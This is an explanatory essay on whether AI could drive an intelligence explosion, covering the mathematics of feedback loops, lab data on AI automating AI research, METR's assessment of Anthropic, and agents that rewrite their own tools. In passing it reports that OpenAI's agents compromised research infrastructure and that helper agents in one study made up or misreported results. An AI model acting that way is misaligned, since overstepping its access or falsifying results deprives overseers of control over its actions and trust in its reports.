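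When r = 2 and k and A both start at 1, A becomes infinite after one year in the continuous equation. If the loop instead moves in yearly steps, each adding A² to A, the values are 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is much faster than exponential growth, but A is finite after five years and will still be finite after five hundred. To reach infinity by a given date, a loop would need either one infinite gain or infinitely many steps, and a loop with a fixed generation time has neither.

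Infinitely many steps can fit into a finite time if they get shorter quickly enough. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs that take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they make the next doubling in one year and the one after that in half a year. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ and so on, never exceeds four years, so computing speed would become infinite at the end of the fourth year.

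Ord proves that a loop reaches infinity in finite time if, and only if, its generation times add up to a finite total and its gains add up to an infinite one. Generation times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite. A loop with those generation times would never reach infinity in finite time, even if each step multiplied A by 2^A. Solomonoff's generation times do have a finite total, so adding just 1 to A at each step would be enough.

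The theorem matters because generation times almost certainly have a minimum. Suppose that Solomonoff's researchers could never finish a doubling in less than three months. The first four doublings would still take three years and nine months. After that, speed would double every three months. By the end of year four, computers would be 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of infinitely fast. Growth from then on would be exponential, but still very fast, at a factor of 16 a year.

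Ord thinks a real intelligence explosion might follow a similar path. Progress would begin at the steady exponential pace of human research. As AI took over more of the work, generation times would fall and growth would accelerate. Once generation times could fall no further, the acceleration would stop, and growth would continue at a steady, much faster exponential rate before eventually leveling off.

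A rising growth rate is therefore poor evidence of an approaching singularity. In Ord's example, an AI measure grows by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after. If the pattern continued, the measure would eventually grow faster than any exponential, but it would never become infinite.

### Software, chip design and chip factories

How short generation times could get depends on what AI is improving. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, divide AI development into three loops. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other software. In the chip-design loop, which they call "chip technology", AI does the kind of research done at companies such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and ASML, which builds the machines used to make them. In the chip-production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials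 and build and run the chip factories.

| Loop | Main delay | Chance that it could sustain acceleration by itself | Possible improvement before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About three months to train a new model | About 50% | About a trillion-fold |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make a new stock of chips | About 65% | About a million-fold |
| Chip production | Years to build new factories | About 80% | About a hundred-thousand-fold on Earth |

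The last column measures effective compute, which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently software uses it. The percentages are judgements, and they assume that AI has already automated the whole loop and that neither regulation nor conflict interferes. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* gives the same odds and explains them in words, leaving the mathematics to later work.

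The slowest loop, chip production, is the most likely to accelerate because it depends less on finding new ideas. If robots can build everything that a robot factory needs, then doubling the number of robots doubles the rate at which they build new ones, and any improvement in their design pushes growth above exponential. Chip design has also had high returns. Davidson and colleagues estimate that each past doubling of hardware research produced roughly five doublings in computing power per dollar. But part of that research effort was equipment and other inputs that smarter AI would not automatically supply.

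Software would probably accelerate first, because it involves no physical work and has the shortest generation time. If the software loop accelerated by itself, the change could be sudden. If it did not, progress might still accelerate later through chips, at first slowly enough for people to see new factories being built. Davidson and colleagues also describe a bumpy path, in which software quickly improves about a thousand-fold, then slows until better and more plentiful chips are available. They put the chance that all three loops together would accelerate at about 90 per cent.

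Some software loops take much less than three months. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold (the code that lets a model use tools and plan its work) in seconds. Ord doubts that this could improve the agent much while the model stays the same, because the scaffold is only a small part of what makes AI good at research. At the other extreme, developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

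Davidson and colleagues think all these delays could shrink a great deal. For chip production, they compare factories to fruit flies. A female can lay up to 100 eggs a day, and the eggs become adults in about a week, so a fly population can double its number of brains in days. Physics therefore allows computing hardware to be copied that fast, but general-purpose chips may take longer to make than fly brains, which can't be loaded with new software.

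### Where the growth stops

Even a loop with a short generation time will slow down if A has a ceiling. The usual way to model a ceiling is to subtract a term that starts small and grows:

dA/dt = k·A − k·A²/K

K is the ceiling on A. If K is 1,000 and A is 10, growth is only 1 per cent slower than it would be without a ceiling, and the curve looks exponential. When A reaches 500, the growth rate has halved, and it falls to zero as A approaches 1,000. Ord suggests applying the same kind of ceiling to faster-than-exponential growth, which would let an accelerating loop flatten out without reaching a singularity.

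A loop might level off far below the limits of intelligence. It could exhaust what silicon chips or neural networks can do, run out of training data on subjects that people rarely write about, or stall because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Ord criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would end in something close to omniscience. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn new facts, and it could lose a game if it started from a bad enough position.

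A high limit on software improvement does not guarantee rapid progress either. A trillion-fold improvement is about forty doublings. If each generation of models took three months and brought one doubling, reaching that limit would take ten years. At one doubling a day, which Davidson and colleagues think is conceivable as an eventual top speed, it would take less than six weeks.

### What does A measure?

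Whether a loop seems to accelerate can depend on the scale used to measure it. If A grows as the exponential of an exponential, its logarithm grows only exponentially, so the growth rate for the same AI systems rises when measured by A but stays constant when measured by its logarithm. Whether chess ratings seem to accelerate can also depend on the choice of scale.

Whether a loop has a singularity depends less on the scale. If A becomes infinite on a certain date, so does its logarithm. Ord shows that the answer is the same for all measures that rise without limit together. But some measures do not rise together. For example, if a system's accuracy rises from 99 to 99.9 per cent per task, the average number of tasks until it makes a mistake rises from 100 to 1,000. At 100 per cent accuracy this average becomes infinite, even though the system has only stopped making mistakes on those tasks.

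Ord applies this to the "time horizon", a popular measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. The measure is based on how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI system can complete. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on tasks like those in the test, but it might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and another system might solve far harder problems with less compute.

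Efficiency can also improve without everything else improving. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI optimise algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the economy. Programs that make code run faster are easy to check, so AI might improve quickly at writing them but much more slowly at work where success is hard to judge. The loop could then accelerate with little effect on fields such as medicine.

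An elasticity above 1 is evidence for continued acceleration, but Ord shows that no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends on the elasticity at every later level of ability. He recommends also tracking whether the elasticity is changing and how far generation times can fall. He suggests that governments require the leading AI companies to report their generation times.

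## How much of AI research does AI now do?

The formula r = 1 + λ − β assumes that AI does all the research. In 2026, AI writes most of Anthropic's code and carries out many of its experiments, but people still choose most of the questions and decide which answers to trust.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, rates AI's role in the company's AI research and development on a six-level scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Lü Qian (2026), in *Anthropic Discloses Data on AI R&D Automation*, reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that Anthropic's model Claude led 26 per cent of this work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. "Led" means the second-highest level, at which a person sets a broad goal, Claude does most of the work from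 start to finish, and the person supervises and makes the final decisions. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, and none of the work measured was fully autonomous.

One of Anthropic's examples is a data pipeline that breaks overnight. An engineer gives Claude the error report and tells it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, reruns the pipeline and explains what it did.

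Anthropic acknowledges that the line between collaborating and leading is subjective, so the steep rise is more believable than the exact figure of 26 per cent. A task's share of the work is also a poor guide to its importance, since choosing a question may take an afternoon but a bad choice can waste months.

### Choosing a question and designing a test

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the text that its researchers' coding agents produce into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Output grew in every phase between January and August 2026. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January, and technical help and run monitoring have grown noticeably since. High-level planning is still a minimal fraction of the output.

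This method understates planning because a decision takes far fewer words than a program. But OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

Once someone has chosen the question, AI can design the experiments. In April 2026, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again. Anthropic scored them on how much they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If those were 60 and 80 per cent, closing half the gap would mean reaching 70 per cent.

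Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, or about 80 hours of combined work, assuming normal working hours. The agents closed 97 per cent in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of compute. They had about ten times as much working time as the two people, but at $22.50 of compute an hour, a laboratory can easily buy more of it.

The agents designed every experiment themselves, which is the strongest evidence so far that AI can handle this step. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so the agents always had a measure of progress. Their result didn't transfer cleanly to the much larger models Anthropic offers to customers, so some of what they found may have worked only in the small test setting.

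### Writing the code

AI has taken over more of writing code than of any other step in AI research. Before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code merged into the company's codebase. Anthropic puts the share for May 2026 at more than 80 per cent. It thinks this figure is conservative, because its method misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes lines that other software generated automatically. The company's leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

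The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. The quality of the code doesn't seem to have fallen. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, although not all of them agree.

Some of the extra code is for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that together cut one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic is unlikely to have assigned someone to the job for that long, so Claude did not necessarily save the company four years of research.

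Anthropic measures its models' skill, rather than the volume of their work, by having them speed up a small training program. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Every model gets the same kind of task and has to pass the same correctness checks, so the models can be compared fairly. The number 52 means much less by itself, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. The human benchmark covers only one working day, and a researcher with a month might achieve much more than 4 times.

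### Running the experiments

By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. Before June, its agents worked fewer total hours than its people. The median researcher's daily use of agents would cost more than $600 at OpenAI's public prices, and the 90th-percentile researcher's more than $7,000. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, notes that the median was close to zero in February and rose most steeply from late July. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

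Hours and dollars measure effort rather than results, because an agent can run all night and achieve nothing. OpenAI also reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but its compute had grown significantly since 2025, which would have allowed more experiments anyway.

Changes in how researchers work are more convincing evidence. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for colleagues whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in a main internal help channel also declined. OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where researchers now ask these questions, so AI agents seem to be answering them.

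OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its agents succeeded more often in July than in January at most levels of difficulty. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, measured over the last six months.

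Agents can also disrupt the research they are supposed to run. On 20 July, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It then restored the service with tighter restrictions. The compute going into reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, fell sharply while teams adjusted.

The evidence from other companies is less detailed. Lü reports that Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, credited an agent with most of the two-week job of getting a new model running on Chinese-made chips. Google DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit design that Google has built into its next generation of AI chips.

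Staff surveys probably overstate how much AI helps. In a 2025 Anthropic survey, employees reported using Claude in 60 per cent of their work and being 50 per cent more productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI, though Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), which developed the time-horizon measure, judged that an earlier Anthropic staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and framing and partly because such questions are hard to answer accurately.

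Getting more done at each step of AI research does not necessarily speed up AI progress overall. However, AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, citing METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted from that assessment most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

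### Interpreting the result and deciding what next

Claude interprets results well when it can check its interpretation. In one case, a routine upgrade at Anthropic began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the computers and little else. Claude changed one setting at a time until it had isolated an obscure debugging option, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. It could check each guess by seeing whether a job crashed or kept running. The work took about two hours instead of the usual two to three days.

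Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded at 76 per cent of its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judged whether it had succeeded, and engineers had chosen which tasks to give it, so the rate for research problems in general could be quite different.

To test how well Claude decides what to do next, Anthropic reviewed sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems. It found 129 moments at which the researcher made a choice that led the session off course. It showed various Claude models the work up to each of these moments and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion from Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November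 2025, in 51 per cent of comparisons. For Mythos Preview, the company's best model in April 2026, the figure was 64 per cent.

Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, so these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than they do. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions beat it only about 20 per cent of the time. In a session made up of only these two kinds of moment, Claude would give the better suggestion most of the time only if the researcher had gone wrong at more than two-thirds of them. The test is better evidence that Claude's judgement improved over five months and that it could already be useful as a second opinion.

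### Whole projects judged by experts

An AI that can do each step of a research project fairly well may still fail to complete one, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. Some developers have tested AI on whole projects by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, Sakana AI's system The AI Scientist-v2 produced three papers for a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. But peer review is inconsistent. When the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process were repeated.

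In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tried another method, which they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the central question of a paper that was not yet public, then asked researchers who had written that paper to grade the result. The agent could not look up the answer, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

The research questions came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026. One examined the "personas" that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to rented processors. Its goal was to write a paper good enough for a leading AI conference.

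The agents handled the engineering without human help, apart from one software bug that Kirgis and colleagues had to fix. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing processors. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they could not resolve. The agents' first hypotheses were also good and resembled those the human authors had started with.

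But both papers were clear rejections. On a scale of 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1. The agents had dropped their best ideas after small, weak experiments. The agent studying personas planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and spent most of the remaining time arguing that the model's internal signals did not help detect unusual data. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

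Criticism didn't lead the agents to fix the most serious problems in their research. They asked other AI systems to review their drafts, and the reviews included many of the objections that the human experts made later. But the reviews listed the fatal problems among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims when they should have started again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

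Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments in the final papers. Helper agents made up or misreported results five times, but the main agent caught every case.

These failures are compatible with Mythos Preview's 64 per cent because the two tests measure different skills. In Anthropic's test, a model makes one choice in a session that a person has already set up, whereas in a shadow evaluation an agent has to make hundreds of choices in a row and notice when the whole project needs a new direction. An agent that is usually right about the next experiment could still spend a week on an approach that doesn't work.

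The sample is very small, with two research questions and five runs, including two pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, and they disclose this as a possible bias. A bug in the software that ran the agents forced one agent to restart 14 times and the other five times, and each agent lost some of its context with every restart.

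Kirgis and colleagues repeated the data-detection project with a different model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own agent software. This agent also failed to make a novel contribution. It used more realistic data, but it spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had too little left to test its best one properly.

Neither result shows what the best models can do in December 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time because the company had limited its ability to help with frontier AI research. Their pilots, in which Opus 4.8 worked without its extended reasoning, produced much worse writing and literature reviews, so better models could well produce better papers. *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), a newer benchmark, makes such tests easier to repeat. It takes a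 research direction from a paper's author and grades an agent against that author's criteria, so a weak result can't be due to a badly chosen question.

### Agents that rewrite their own tools

People use "self-improving" for AI systems that do different things. A chatbot that checks and corrects its draft improves one answer, but the improvement doesn't carry over to the next conversation. An agent that rewrites its own tools keeps the benefit for later tasks, even though its underlying model doesn't change. A system that improves the research process goes further by changing how people or machines find the next improvement.

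The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues first described in 2025, rewrites its own tools. It starts with a simple coding agent, a language model with code that lets it read and edit files. The agent looks at tasks it has failed, then proposes and makes a change to its own code. The system tests the new version and uses its score to help decide whether to keep it and build on it. It stores many versions in a branching archive, so it can go back to an older one if a promising line stops improving.

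After 80 rounds, the best version solved 50 per cent of the problems on SWE-bench, a test that uses real software bugs, compared with 20 per cent for the first version. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included editing files in better ways and trying several solutions before choosing one.

This is a feedback loop, since rewriting an agent is a programming task and a better programmer should be better at it. It resembles the version of the argument in which Chalmers replaces intelligence with programming ability. But the language model and some parts of the search process never changed. The first agent was also very basic, which left many easy improvements to find. The rise from 20 to 50 per cent shows that an agent can improve its own tools substantially, but not that it could keep doing so for long.

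AIDE2, from the company Weco, comes closer to improving research itself. It changes the tools and instructions of another AI system that runs experiments automatically. It then tests each change on separate benchmarks and keeps the ones that score better. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, Luna, saving OpenAI's researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that OpenAI's 81-page document on the model's abilities and safety doesn't mention this contribution.

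Kirgis and colleagues tried something similar. After their pilot runs failed, they gave Claude Fable 5, a newer model, the logs and asked it to improve the software that ran their research agents. Fable 5 made broad changes based on a single example and swapped rules around without fixing the main problems. The Darwin Gödel Machine had a test score for every change it made, but Fable 5 had to judge for itself what would make an agent better at research.

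## Is AI's contribution strong enough to sustain acceleration?

The eightfold rise in the code that Anthropic's engineers merge each day has not made the company's models improve eight times as fast. Writing code is only part of research, and research is only one of the things that make models more capable.

Suppose that researchers spend half their time writing code and AI lets them write it eight times as fast. The rest of their work takes as long as before, so they get about 1.8 times as much done. They also need compute to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

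labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If compute stays the same, 1.8 times as much labour makes software progress only 37 per cent faster. Models also improve because companies train them with more compute. If algorithmic efficiency normally triples each year and training compute quadruples, that speed-up in software progress raises their combined growth rate by about 16 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how an eightfold gain in coding can become a modest gain in AI progress.

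### A loop strength of about 0.59

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI's real contribution is large enough for acceleration to sustain itself. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Rearranged for the available data, their rule for adding up feedback loops becomes a product of three numbers, which must exceed 1:

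1 × 0.09 × 6.5 ≈ 0.59

The 1 is the return to research, which is the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency for each 1 per cent of growth in research effort. Efficiency and effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. The 0.09 means that each additional ECI point makes research 9 per cent more productive. The 6.5 means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 ECI points.

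One ECI point therefore requires roughly 15 per cent more efficiency, and so roughly 15 per cent more research effort. If each point made research 15 per cent more productive, AI would supply all the extra effort needed for the next point, and the loop would reach the threshold. With a gain of 9 per cent, a company has to keep adding people or compute to maintain its pace. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

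The 9 per cent is the weakest of the three numbers. Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it, so they estimated it roughly from two models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, when studies had not yet shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic's staff estimated in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded.

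The survey is weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Controlled trials can't easily replace the survey. An early trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes signs that later models speed them up, but the trial method has become unreliable.

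Even if the fourfold figure is right, it describes people's productivity, while the formula uses the gain in total research effort, which includes compute. In Greenblatt's model, quadrupling labour multiplies total effort by only about 2.1. The gain would then be 5 per cent per point, and the loop's strength would fall to about 0.3.

But an average over 16 points can understate recent gains. If productivity had doubled over the first 11 points and doubled again over the last five, each of those five would have raised it by about 15 per cent, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point probably is increasing, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

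The return to research is also uncertain. Published estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves differ widely, partly because some cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, while others cover the whole process. The table shows how the result varies with the estimate if research effort still triples each year and each ECI point is still worth 9 per cent.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Strength of the loop |
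|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times (pretraining, small models) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.5 times (pretraining, largest models) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 3 times (the value they used) | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 10 times (whole process) | 2.1 | 1.2 |

Changing a single estimate can therefore move the loop across the threshold. The last row probably overstates the loop's strength, because research effort may also have grown more than threefold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort had also grown tenfold in a year, the return would be back to 1.

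### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published the most detailed outside assessment of AI's effect on a leading laboratory. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

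METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

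Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that including unreleased models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. With only the public models, one could argue that Claude Mythos had been a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged.

Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guessed AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, but stressed that this was very uncertain. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although researchers told METR about "signs of life". METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over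 the next year.

Outsiders cannot check the 80 per cent figure because Anthropic redacted information that it said could help other developers move faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, both of which the calibration lacks. METR acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question.

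Some signs suggest that the acceleration began before the assessment. Anthropic said in a public document in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of that document. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

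### Does the assessment change the calibration?

If AI has doubled the speed of AI progress, it must have made researchers much more than twice as productive. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, assumes this would require algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, labour would have to become four to nine times as productive, because the gain in labour is the square of the gain in algorithmic progress. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she thinks the current figure may be about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

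A tenfold gain doesn't necessarily put the loop's strength above 1, even though it sounds much larger than the fourfold gain in the calibration. Under Cotra's assumption, ten times the labour is equivalent to about 3.2 times the research effort. To average 15 per cent per ECI point, that gain must have occurred within about eight points, but Anthropic's public models had already gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. If the gain built up steadily over all those points, the loop's strength would be below 0.5. If most of it came with the last few models, the strength could now be close to 1 or above it. METR's result makes a recent gain more plausible, but the published data don't show when it occurred.

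AI could also double the speed of progress without making that speed keep rising. A laboratory that adopts a much better coding agent could speed up and then settle at its new pace, or even slow down again as ideas became harder to find. The leading laboratories have also been adding staff and compute, so a speed-up at one of them need not be self-sustaining.

Tadepalli thinks this extra compute explains much of Anthropic's speed-up. METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute for experiments. In Greenblatt's model, a tenfold gain in labour makes software progress about 3.5 times as fast, and so does a 3.5-fold gain in both labour and research compute. Tadepalli calculates that allowing for the extra compute reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. This result depends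 on how much compute Anthropic added, which Tadepalli infers largely from the company's incentives. The distinction matters because extra chips are an outside input to the loop unless AI earns the money to buy them.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts by a pseudonymous writer, suggests a different cause. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, around the time the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they may have been getting the same boost later. After the jump, OpenAI's rate of progress stayed roughly steady, as we would expect from a new training method rather than a self-reinforcing loop.

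Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of nostalgebraist's explanation. It compared several curves by how well they predicted data not used to fit them, found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, and linked it to reasoning models. METR's lower figure for all developers also fits the idea that laboratories sped up at different times. But METR had evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, and its claim that AI is the main cause covers only the *current* acceleration. A new training method could therefore have started the acceleration, with AI now sustaining it. If the pace keeps rising through 2027 without another such method, nostalgebraist's explanation will become much less convincing.

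### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up the laboratory's AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. The laboratory's internal index of AI capabilities had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

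About a month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview under the headline *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

Both accounts can be true because the October report is about whether progress sped up, while Kavukcuoglu was talking about what contributed to it. If ideas are getting harder to find, a laboratory may need increasing help from AI just to maintain a steady pace. AI could then be a major cause of progress without causing any acceleration. AI could also help a company release models more often while each release brings a smaller improvement.

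The dates explain less, because although a new internal model could have made a difference within a month, DeepMind would need more than a few weeks of data to tell a new trend from one good result. The October finding is based on measurements, so it deserves more weight than a remark in an interview.

Differences between labs may well explain why METR found a speed-up at Anthropic while DeepMind found none at its own. DeepMind may use AI less in its research, or have adopted reasoning models at a different time. Each company also uses its own index, so the same improvement could look larger on one than the other. An outside team could test this by applying one index to both companies' unreleased models. Until someone does, it would be a mistake to treat Anthropic's doubling as the pace of the whole industry.

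### Could a shortage of compute stop the loop?

A laboratory that can run a million AI researchers may still lack the compute to test most of their ideas. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development compute for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model, and only about 10 per cent for the final training of its models.

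How much this matters depends on whether labour can replace experimental compute. Suppose AI gives a laboratory a hundred times as much research labour but no more compute. If the laboratory was already using all its compute, and every idea needs a fixed amount of compute to test, progress does not speed up at all. In Greenblatt's model, researchers can partly make up for scarce compute by choosing and designing experiments better, and software progress becomes about 13 times as fast.

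Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to find out which case is closer to reality in their 2025 paper *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* They studied how AI laboratories changed their mix of researchers and compute as the relative prices changed. When compute gets cheaper compared with salaries, a laboratory should shift strongly towards compute if it can easily substitute compute for researchers, but hardly change its mix if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

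Labour seemed able to replace compute quite easily if they assumed that small experiments are good enough, but hardly at all if they assumed that experiments have to be nearly as large as the training of the newest models. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether experiments need to grow as training does.

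The ideal test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, but that would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories run the test with AI labour instead of people, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either one, labour and compute would be poor substitutes for each other.

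Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that scarce compute need not stop the loop. AI researchers could test ideas on small models and abandon bad experiments early. Better algorithms would also reduce the compute that many experiments need. If algorithmic efficiency tripled, a laboratory could train three times as many models of a given ability on the same chips.

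These replies work best for ideas whose value is visible in small models. *On the origin of algorithmic progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that algorithmic improvements have helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the lower of compute and algorithmic efficiency. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising efficiency to 1,000 leaves capability at 100 unless compute also rises.

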